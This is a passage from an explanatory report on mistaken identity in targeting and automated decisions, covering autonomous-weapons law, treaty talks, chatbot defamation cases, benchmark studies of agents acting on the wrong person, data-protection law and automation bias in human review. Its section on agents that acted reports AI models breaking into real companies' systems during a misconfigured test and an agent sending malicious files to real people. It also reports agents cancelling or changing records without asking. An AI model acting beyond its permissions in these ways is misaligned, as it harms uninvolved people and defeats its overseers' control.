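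A state responsible for a breach must make full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology. A court that can order this may be hard to find. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that states have immunity in one another's national courts for what their armed forces do in an armed conflict. That ruling could defeat the proceedings Iran has begun in Europe. The United States has sometimes paid without accepting liability. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed eight years earlier, when the crew of an American warship mistook an airliner for a fighter jet.

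### Autonomous weapons and generalised profiles

All these rules are easier to apply when someone chooses a particular target than when a weapon matches whatever it detects to a general target profile. The ICRC argues that no such profile can capture everything that determines whether a person may be attacked. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from an army base to sell them would look the same on camera as one who steals them for the enemy, but the first keeps his protection from attack and the second may lose it.

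Surrender raises a similar problem. A soldier laying down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may produce much the same sensor data. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC adds that an army using a swarm of weapons that could not recognise surrender or wounds might in effect be fighting on the basis that there would be no survivors, which the law forbids.

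For these reasons, it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would still allow autonomous weapons to be used against warships and radars, which rarely change status between the weapon's activation and its strike. It cites landmines as a precedent. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, while anti-vehicle mines remain legal under restrictions.

Wood thinks arguments of this kind misread distinction. He argues that the rule applies to attacks, not to weapons. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a cleaner, yet nobody concludes that all bombing is unlawful. The person who uses an autonomous weapon must understand its limits and keep it out of places where those limits would make the attack unlawful.

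Wood illustrates this with an enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work inside, and the headquarters is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that if both weapons are available, the attacker must use the drone.

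One could object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone selects the cleaner as a target. Wood answers that the drone is not an agent and does not attack anyone in the legal sense. In Wood's view, the commander is the attacker and directs both weapons at the same headquarters, so the cleaner's death is incidental in both cases.

This argument is persuasive for the headquarters, where the drone spares people whom a lawful bomb would have killed. It is less persuasive if the same drone patrols a town looking for fighters. No building there is the military target, and the army could not lawfully bomb the whole town, so there is no lawful bombing to compare the drone with. If an army could count each misidentified resident as incidental harm, it could turn almost any mistake about a person's status into a question of proportionality, and the presumption of civilian status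 would give people very little protection.

Wood also argues that critics demand more of machines than the law requires of people. Infantry clearing a trench may be able to see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, but a pilot overhead often cannot, and the law does not require the pilot to know. The law protects those who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, so neither soldiers nor machines have to guess at intentions that nobody has expressed. Human soldiers fighting an enemy without uniforms also often cannot identify that enemy until someone starts shooting, and they must hold their fire until then.

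The comparison is fair, but it does not settle whether a given machine should be used in a given place. A soldier who is unsure can wait, shout a warning or ask someone. Whether a machine can do anything equivalent depends on its design. The ICRC and Wood both rely on the rule that attackers must choose the means that minimises civilian harm, but the ICRC expects it to favour a weapon that a person can stop, while Wood expects it sometimes to favour the machine. Reliable error rates for both options, measured in the same conditions, would help to decide between them.

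### Who verifies after activation

Sari focuses on when the user of an autonomous weapon must complete verification. The ICRC holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the user must make all legal assessments by then. Sari replies that the duty concerns the specific object attacked, which nobody knows at that point. A commander may be sure that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but this does not establish that the vehicle in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher rather than a lorry.

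He concludes that the user cannot fully meet the duty when activating the weapon. People build the profile and decide that this type of object is a military objective, and the weapon later matches a particular object to the profile. Part of verification therefore takes place inside the weapon. Because proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, a user who has not yet verified the target cannot complete the proportionality assessment either.

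The ICRC's view leads to strict limits on the type of target and on the area and duration of use. Under Sari's analysis, legal compliance depends partly on the quality of the match, so a commander would need to know how often the weapon confuses lorries with launchers in that terrain. Neither position removes the risk of a status error, because a correct match to the profile does not show who is using the vehicle.

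### The treaty talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. Their expert group's latest draft definition, dated June 2026, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. It excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

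That exclusion covers most of the mistaken strikes described so far, because people approved the targets, even if software had proposed them. Some delegations worry that a state could avoid the rules by having someone approve each machine-selected target without real scrutiny. Sari suggests defining selection broadly and examining which tasks people and machines each perform.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's speech to delegates. Its mandate, quoted in a UN conference document (2025), had been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be.

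According to JURIST, the experts have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument because the November review conference did not open treaty negotiations. They will also recommend whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 member states can block the rest.

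Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the conference's result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes further than the old one, since the experts must now write an instrument and not just its elements, but no state has to accept what they write.

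### US Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, sets out American policy on these weapons. Sari cites that version. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, though the Pentagon can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

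The directive also requires measures to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Those measures would not help someone targeted deliberately because of a false file, and the directive does not cover software that only proposes targets. Because it is a policy and not a treaty, the Pentagon can change it without the consent of any other state.

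### Outside armed conflict

Distinction applies only in armed conflict. Elsewhere, human rights law governs lethal force, and membership of an armed group does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Police and soldiers may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Even if they have correctly identified a wanted man and his file is accurate, they must arrest him rather than kill him if they can.

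The law allows for some mistakes. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army because they believed the three were about to detonate a bomb. The suspects were carrying no weapons or detonator. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1995 that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. But it also found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had planned the operation badly and presented mistaken assumptions to the soldiers as facts.

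In July 2005 London police were looking for a man who had tried to bomb the city's transport system. They watched a block of flats linked to him and followed another resident, Jean Charles de Menezes, to an underground station, where officers shot him dead. Prosecutors charged no individual officers, but in 2007 a jury convicted the police force of endangering the public through failures in how it ran the operation. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights found that the decision not to charge individual officers did not violate the right to life.

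## Software agents that act on named people

A software agent is an AI model that carries out tasks through tools such as search, email and databases. Companies use agents to answer customers, research suppliers and update accounts. Like an officer with a watchlist, an agent often starts from a name and must work out which person the name refers to. It can then act within seconds, before anyone has checked the match.

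### From a name to a stopped payment

Suppose a charity tells its agent to check whether a new caterer, Elena Marsh, has any unpaid court judgments, and to stop her payment if she does. The agent searches the web and finds material on two caterers called Elena Marsh. The charity hired the one in Leeds. The one in Bristol owes a former landlord £4,000, according to a court record. The agent treats the court record and the Leeds caterer's website as being about the same person, writes a report on her and stops her payment.

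The agent made the link error when it combined the two women's details in one profile. Everything in the report is true of one woman or the other. Linkage software of the kind Fellegi and Sunter designed would have produced a score for the match. A language model often decides whether records match as an incidental part of its reasoning about the task.

AI agents sometimes identify the wrong person on very little evidence. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failed searches by AI agents, describes a test in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 had to identify someone from three clues about their life and marriage. A page from a crossword-solving site appeared in its search results, and the model settled on Peter Biar Ajak, although the correct surname was Chikwe.

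An agent may also start to treat its first guess as established. In an example from *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), sources disagreed about whether a woman's birth name was Prevett or Robertson. The agent preferred the source that gave Prevett and searched for that name next, which would mainly have found more pages that used it. A corrected search looked for the order in which she had held her names and found that Robertson came from her second marriage. The agent's first guess was right, but its original search could hardly have shown it to be wrong.

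Agents can separate namesakes when they look for details that differ. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) describes an agent that had to write about Christos P. Panagopoulos, a Greek diplomat who shares his name with a physicist. It ran 20 rounds of searches, compared birthplace, education and career dates, and kept 25 of 245 results, none of them about the physicist. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that builds profiles of experts, checks for namesakes before it collects anything. If it finds any, it asks the user to pick one, or stops if no user is present.

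### A wrong note in memory

Many agents save notes for later tasks. If the charity's agent saves "Elena Marsh: unpaid court judgment", another agent that drafts a reference for her next month may read the note instead of searching again. Nothing in the note shows that there are two women. Anyone who compares the report, the stopped payment and the reference will find that they agree, because all three rest on the same mistake of treating the two women as one.

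Memory also concentrates an agent's errors on fewer people. Suppose an agent saves notes on 1,000 people, 1% of the notes contain a stranger's details, and it uses each note in 20 later tasks. The share of tasks that go wrong is still 1%, or 200 of 20,000, but those errors fall on ten people, 20 times each, rather than on 200 people once each.

An agent can store a bad rule as well as a bad fact. In an example from *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent failed a task because it entered people's names where the email tool needed addresses. It then wrote itself a guideline to look up addresses first. If several contacts matched, it would choose by exact name, same city or most recent contact, and ask the user only if the choice was still unclear. This would prevent the original error, but the agent could now send a message meant for one Sergei to another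 because the user had written to the second more recently.

The charity's note omits its sources and the candidates the agent rejected, which would have let a later agent recheck the match.

### Chatbots that made false statements about real people

In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, software gave a false answer about someone, and any further action came from people who read it.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, it answered that he had murdered his two sons, aged seven and ten, who had been found dead in a pond near Trondheim. None of this had happened, though Holmen said the answer had the age gap between his sons roughly right. The digital rights group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority in a filing dated 20 March 2025 (noyb, *Complaint*).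 OpenAI replied that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT. Ireland's regulator has since taken over as lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending about ten months after the filing.

No one has identified another man who committed the crime that ChatGPT attributed to Holmen. The crime is therefore probably fictional, which would make this a status error rather than a link error.

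Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the customers had seen AI-generated text at the top of Google's results, which falsely said the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. Executives tried to correct the claim with Google's tools, failed, and sued Google for defamation in March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* counts at least six such AI defamation suits in the United States in two years.

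A mix-up between two people is more likely in the case of James Keene, an American author. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his complaint, which alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women, and placed him in Butner, North Carolina. Keene is known for befriending Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in prison on behalf of the FBI. Hall is serving a life sentence and has been held at Butner, so the software may have attributed his record to Keene. Keene alleges that the false statements continued until late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them. A judge let part of his case proceed that month, but no court has decided whether his allegations are true.

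OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) describes how an AI summary called the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac a sex offender, which led to a concert being cancelled. The summary no longer appears, according to Search Engine Journal, but the concert was not reinstated.

### Agents that acted

Confirmed public cases of an agent acting on the wrong person are very hard to find, but this is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Someone who receives a misdirected email may assume that a human sent it, and a company that mistakenly stops someone's payments and then restores them has little reason to announce it.

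The closest well-documented case involves a company. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. According to eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured*, the models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Freestone (2026) writes in *AI Test Targeted Real Companies After Naming Error* that a model extracted credentials and reached a live production database. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

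Other incidents concern agents that acted without permission. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent sent malicious files to real people (Human Resources Director, *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test*, 2026). In September, a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their account without consent, but nobody has confirmed this (Hindustan Times, *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, 2026). Neither report describes an agent that mistook one person for another.

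### How often agents choose the wrong record

In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" about a product launch. The models always chose the right tool, but with four ordinary methods they acted on the wrong person or object in 24% to 26% of runs. They made no such errors when the request was clear, and erred in 20% of runs when more than one candidate matched the name. When nothing in the task showed which candidate the user meant, they still acted at least 92% of the time. The four methods required the model to pick a candidate, so the overall error rate partly reflects the rules of the test.

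A more cautious method let the agent act only if its best candidate scored above a minimum and was clearly ahead of the next:

best score > τ and best score − second-best score > δ

Here τ is the minimum score and δ is the minimum lead. The experiment prompted the models to make this comparison and did not use a separately calibrated score. Wrong actions fell from 26% to zero, but completed tasks fell from 74% to about 32%, so the rule held up about 1.6 correct actions for every wrong one it prevented. The experiment counted a held-up task as unfinished, even though a real user might have answered the agent's question in seconds.

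In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and varied what the search tool showed them. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations are under that name. The study had 16 tasks of this type, and cancellations and deletions were irreversible. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted without asking.

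| What the search returned | Up to 36 earlier models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the tool listed or counted a second record, the newest models always noticed it. When the tool gave no sign of a second record, they acted almost as often as when there was none. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can read only the same information whether there is one Sophia Silva or two, it must act equally often in both cases before it asks a question. A more intelligent model has the same limit, and an instruction to be careful makes it hesitate equally in both cases.

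The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks from a standard test of retail agents. When the store's search tool returned the stranger's account first, 13 earlier models changed that account in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The next table shows the earlier models' results when the simulated customer knew their own street, averaged over tests that returned the stranger's account first and tests that returned it second.

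| What the search tool did | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the stranger's details | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returned every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returned every match with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returned an account only after the customer gave a matching street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

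When only one customer had that name, the models' completion rate was 66%, so the street check barely reduced completion. The 7.6% in the third row understates what the agents disclosed, because it excludes street names. The agents read out the stranger's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this was possible, because they asked customers to choose between the two addresses.

Checking a person's street prevents honest mix-ups, but an impostor who knows the street would pass. The name collision was also artificial. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 search tools and found few that return only the first match, and most of the clear examples were in tests. Tools that limit their results usually show at least ten. That is enough to reveal that two people share a name, but it may leave some people out when the name is very common.

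Models do worse when an ambiguity appears in the middle of a long search. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 mostly Chinese questions with 463 built-in ambiguities, 38% of which were descriptions that fitted several people or things. Models could ask a simulated user for the missing clue. Without a hint that a question might be unclear, the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41% and Claude Opus 4.7 40%. When told to watch for ambiguity, Gemini answered 53% correctly, but Claude fell to 39% although it asked the user almost twice as many questions. Models that kept searching when they should have asked did worse than models that guessed.

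### What a rule to ask would save and cost

An agent that picks the right person 99% of the time would do well on any of these tests, but if it took 10,000 actions a day, it would still act on the wrong person 100 times a day.

Suppose that 450 of the 10,000 actions involve two close candidates and that the agent picks wrongly in 20% of those, the rate Suresh Babu and Indukuri found for colliding names. That accounts for 90 of the 100 errors. If the agent asked the user whenever two candidates were close, it would ask 450 questions a day. If users always answered correctly, this would prevent all 90 errors, or one for every five questions. At 30 seconds per question, users would spend three and three-quarter hours a day answering.

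The other ten errors would remain, because the agent found only one candidate in those cases and so would not ask the user to choose. If users also chose wrongly 2% of the time, they would add nine errors, for a total of 19.

Tepping proposed weighing harms when linking records, and the same method can decide when an agent should ask which person is meant. If a wrong calendar invitation takes ten minutes to sort out and a question takes half a minute, the agent should ask when the chance that it has the wrong person exceeds 5%, which is half a minute divided by ten minutes. If it is sending someone's medical results, and a mistake would do as much harm as 1,000 lost minutes, the threshold falls to 0.05%. Using one threshold for both would make the agent ask too often about invitations or too seldom about medical results.

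This calculation assumes that the questions are useful. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested asking for clarification when general questions were ambiguous. Wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but conversations grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2 and accuracy dropped from 63% to 60%. On average, the model repeated itself almost twice per conversation and asked nearly one irrelevant question. Asking "Is she the caterer in Leeds or the one in Bristol?" would probably help a manager who has never heard of the second Elena Marsh, while "Which Elena Marsh do you mean?" may not.

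### The law on inaccurate personal data

Distinction protects civilians from attack and does not cover a stopped payment. Civil rules apply instead. They protect everyone, regardless of what a person has done, but how they apply depends on what the agent did with the information.

In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(d), on which noyb based Holmen's complaint, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This covers the Bristol woman's debt in the Leeds woman's profile, and would also cover a debt that the right woman had paid off last year. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model. Deleting one answer is easy, but a company cannot simply look up and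 correct a single entry in a language model as it can in a database. The agent's saved notes are much easier to correct, provided somebody knows which later tasks relied on them.

If an agent emails one customer's details to another, that is usually a personal data breach. The organisation must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The GDPR does not apply to a private person who uses an agent for purely personal purposes.

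Article 22 of the GDPR forbids, with some exceptions, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When an exception applies, the person affected can usually demand that a human review the decision. The rule clearly covers an agent that rejects a loan application on its own, but not one that sends a meeting invitation to the wrong person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The rule may therefore still apply when a company has an employee approve whatever the agent proposes.

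The United States has a narrower rule, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that sell reports on people for decisions about credit, jobs or housing to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The Act covered TransUnion's terrorist alerts, which matched people by name alone. It would probably also cover a business that sells agent-written reports on job applicants, but it may not cover an employer whose agent searches the web for the employer's own use.

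Defamation law applies when someone publishes a false and damaging statement about an identifiable person. A link error can easily produce such a statement, because a true statement about one person's conviction is false when attached to a namesake. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls this "entity conflation" and notes that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. One of them, in Munich, ruled on Google AI Overviews that had linked two publishers to scams. According to ASIS International, Google did not correct the text after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, and argued that it was not responsible. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google disputes the ruling.

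American plaintiffs have a harder task, because even a private individual generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters, partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false claim about him had not believed it. Wolf River says its customers did believe Google's claims and acted on them.

### Verifying before acting when harm can be undone

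The GDPR's requirement to take "every reasonable step" resembles the law of war's duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Both are duties of effort, so an honest mistake does not necessarily breach them. However, correcting a record after the harm can remedy a delayed invoice but not the killing of a man in his home. Civil law can therefore let an agent act first and correct errors later in some cases where an army may not.

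Zhao and colleagues propose a standard for agents that act on assumptions, such as that only one Elena Marsh exists. The agent must either confirm the assumption or ask the user about it before acting, or tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

Current practice falls short of that last option. When the researchers gave 13 earlier models a tool for undoing their actions, those that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two records, 11 told the user about the second record in at most half of those runs. When they did not, the tool was of little use, because the user would not know there was anything to undo.

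Whether an action can be undone also depends on the person it affects. The charity can release Elena Marsh's payment with one click, but if it takes three weeks to notice the mistake, she may already have missed her rent. The sender of an email can apologize, but the recipient has already read it, and others may have copied a public post before it is deleted. In each case, the user who could reverse the action may be satisfied with it, and the person it harms may never have heard of the agent.

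The military order of checking first and acting afterwards is therefore right for public accusations, permanent deletions and messages that disclose private facts. It would be excessive for an unsent draft. Stopping a payment lies between the two. The agent could write to Marsh that the charity plans to withhold her money in three days because of a judgment in Bristol, and give the court and case number. She could then point out the mistake before it cost her anything, like a voter who receives a letter about her citizenship. The charity would have to send the letter to the address on her invoice, because the address in the merged profile might be the other woman's.

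## Whether a human reviewer can catch the error in time

Elena Marsh could correct a letter about her payment because she knows which city she lives in, but the charity manager who approves the agent's decision to stop the payment may not know this. Most of the systems described so far leave the final decision to someone in the manager's position, and the organisations that use them cite this person as the safeguard against mistakes.

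To catch a mistaken referent, a reviewer needs information from outside the system under review, time to use it, and the power to refuse. Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing on military AI similarly lists training, information, time and procedures. Analysts at the US terrorist screening centre could catch link errors within minutes because they had a classified file with more identifying details and the officer who phoned them could question the traveller. These checks would not have exposed a status error such as the one in Rahinah Ibrahim's case.

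### A second look at the same record

A reviewer can catch a mistake by rereading the record if the mistake is visible there, like the word "dismissed" in Mansi Reddy Bushireddy's entry. A link error may leave no visible sign. If an analyst has put a militant's calls in his cousin's file, the file looks just as it would if the cousin had made the calls himself. A reviewer who sees only the file will approve it equally often in either case. Zhao and colleagues proved the same limit for software agents that see one Sophia Silva where there are two.

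A reviewer who cannot tell wrong names from right ones will not lower the error rate by being stricter. If 10% of the names on a list of 37,000 are wrong, and their files look the same as the others, a reviewer who rejects one name in five would remove 740 wrong names and 6,660 right ones. Of the 29,600 names left, 10% would still be wrong.

Rereading a target entry also does not reveal that its status is outdated. An officer who reread the entry for the school in Minab would have found the same description of a military site. Human Rights Watch warns that people in this position apply the law to a description they cannot check. Secrecy can cause this problem as easily as technology can, for instance when the army classifies the data behind a score or a company treats its method as a trade secret.

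A reviewer can also have formal authority to refuse but little practical ability to use it. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, explain why a person nominally in control may still defer to software, and point to reports that Israeli officers treated Lavender's output as a human decision. An officer who must justify rejections but not approvals has a strong reason to approve targets.

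### The hours that 37,000 names would take

One Israeli officer reported a review time of 20 seconds per target. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names on the longest version of Lavender's list in about 206 hours. At half an hour per name, the review would take 18,500 hours.

| Time per name | Total hours | Time for 50 analysts working eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | half a day |
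| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 8 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 46 days |

The 20-second figure is disputed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call early reports of checks lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing The Washington Post, they suggest that how Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the officers' checks belong further down the table, but nobody has published an average length for them.

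An army can review each target before attacking it without first reviewing its whole list. Israel announced that it had attacked 15,000 targets of all types in the first 35 days of the war. Reviewing each for half an hour would have taken 7,500 hours, which about 27 analysts could have covered by working eight hours every day. That is few people for an army at war, so limited staff time is a weak excuse for checking a target for only a few seconds. The lack of independent information about each man is a more serious obstacle, because extra time doesn't help an analyst who has nothing else to check.

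The result of a review depends on two rates. If N is the number of names, e the share that are wrong, c the share of wrong names the reviewer catches and r the share of right names the reviewer rejects by mistake, then:

wrong names left = N × e × (1 − c)

right names rejected = N × (1 − e) × r

If 10% of the 37,000 names on a list are wrong, a reviewer who catches half the errors leaves 1,850 wrong names on it. The next table also accounts for the targets that several hypothetical reviewers wrongly reject.

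| Reviewer | Wrong names left | Right names rejected | Share of remaining list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 3,700 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches half the errors, wrongly rejects 2% | 1,850 | 666 | 5.4% |
| Catches half the errors, wrongly rejects 10% | 1,850 | 3,330 | 5.8% |
| Catches 90% of errors, wrongly rejects 30% | 370 | 9,990 | 1.6% |

A wrongly rejected fighter may go on to kill people. But the army can reconsider him if better evidence turns up, and it cannot reverse a strike. Mistaken rejections are also easier to notice than correct ones. The reviewer in the third row makes 5,180 rejections, and 64% of them are mistakes. A commander may hear about some of the wrongly rejected fighters when they attack his troops, but nobody reports the civilians who are alive because a reviewer removed them from a list. Over time, this will tend to push reviewers towards approving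 more.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it should be followed.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each plane belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether they described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether they called it extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

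Participants switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, switching depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

However, a switch is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, where guessing would average 2.5. Taking advice may be sensible for someone that unsure.

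In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

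Those percentages understate the problem because their denominators include trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the rates in trials with wrong advice were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The estimates are adjusted for how well people had done in practice, which matters because the cadets were much better at the task, answering 77% correctly compared with 52% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the remaining gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

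They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is less reliable, because it is meant to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds had an AI adviser, which gives roughly 520 AI-advised trials in total. The study counts 516, so the 45% seems to include many people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

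Officers who approve targets may do worse than the cadets, for several reasons. The cadets gave an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer usually sees the software's proposal first. The cadets also had independent evidence, the picture and the guide. Their adviser was wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has approved nine right names for every wrong one has had little practice in refusing. But an officer with lives at stake may take more care than a student answering a survey for a tiny amount of course credit.

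The experiment suggests a simple change to how armies review targets. A reviewer could see the raw evidence and record a judgement before the software shows its own. This would reduce the software's influence on the reviewer, though it could not make up for evidence missing from the file.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

Human reviewers can miss an error even when they have hours to catch it, as a US drone strike in Kabul showed. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, US forces were looking for another attacker, who they believed would use a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews and analysts picked out such a car after it stopped at a building they had linked to Islamic State, and followed it for about eight hours. They then fired a missile at it beside a family's home, killing ten civilians, seven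 of them children.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. According to a New York Times investigation, he had spent the day driving colleagues around the city and had filled containers with water to take home. The people watching him believed he was loading explosives.

There is no public evidence that software chose the car, so the case is a test of human judgement alone. The watchers had hours of live video from several drones and could have called off the attack, but they had no source that could identify the driver. They had made a link error by attaching intelligence about an attacker to another man's car. Almost everything they learned afterwards came from the same overhead video.

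White Corollas are very common in Kabul, and an aid worker's driver is as likely as a bomber to stop at offices and load containers. Observations that are equally likely in both cases don't change the odds that the driver is a bomber, even if there are 20 of them in an afternoon. Yet the watchers seem to have counted each new stop as further support for their suspicion. Finding out who worked in the offices the car visited would have been more useful than another eight hours of video.

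Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that nobody had broken the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the operation, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss at the time. He recommended that strike teams include someone assigned to question their conclusions. Even with no other source of information, that person could have asked what an innocent driver's day would look like from the air.

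### When a witness confirms the software's choice

Police who use face recognition also have time to check a match, and they often have a witness. The software compares a suspect's picture, perhaps from a shop's camera, with a gallery of images such as driving licence photographs, and returns the closest faces. American police forces usually treat the result as a lead that an officer must confirm.

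In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches. A facial recognition search had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence. Detectives then put his photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had only seen the theft on video. She picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

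The software and the contractor both picked Williams because his face resembled that of the man in the video, so her choice only appeared to be a second piece of evidence.

In February 2023 the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a search returned her photograph and the victim picked it from a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not described a pregnant woman. In 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a similar search and identification by the victim. According to The New York Times, he was about 20 centimetres taller than the man the victim had described, and his phone's location suggested he had been miles away. In both cases, the police had or could have obtained independent evidence that would have cleared the suspect.

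The Washington Post had counted eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by January 2025. It concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of these people beforehand with basic checks, such as checking alibis and comparing tattoos. Eight is a minimum, because police often do not tell defendants that they used the software. The total number of searches is unknown, so these cases cannot give an error rate.

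### Why a larger gallery produces better lookalikes

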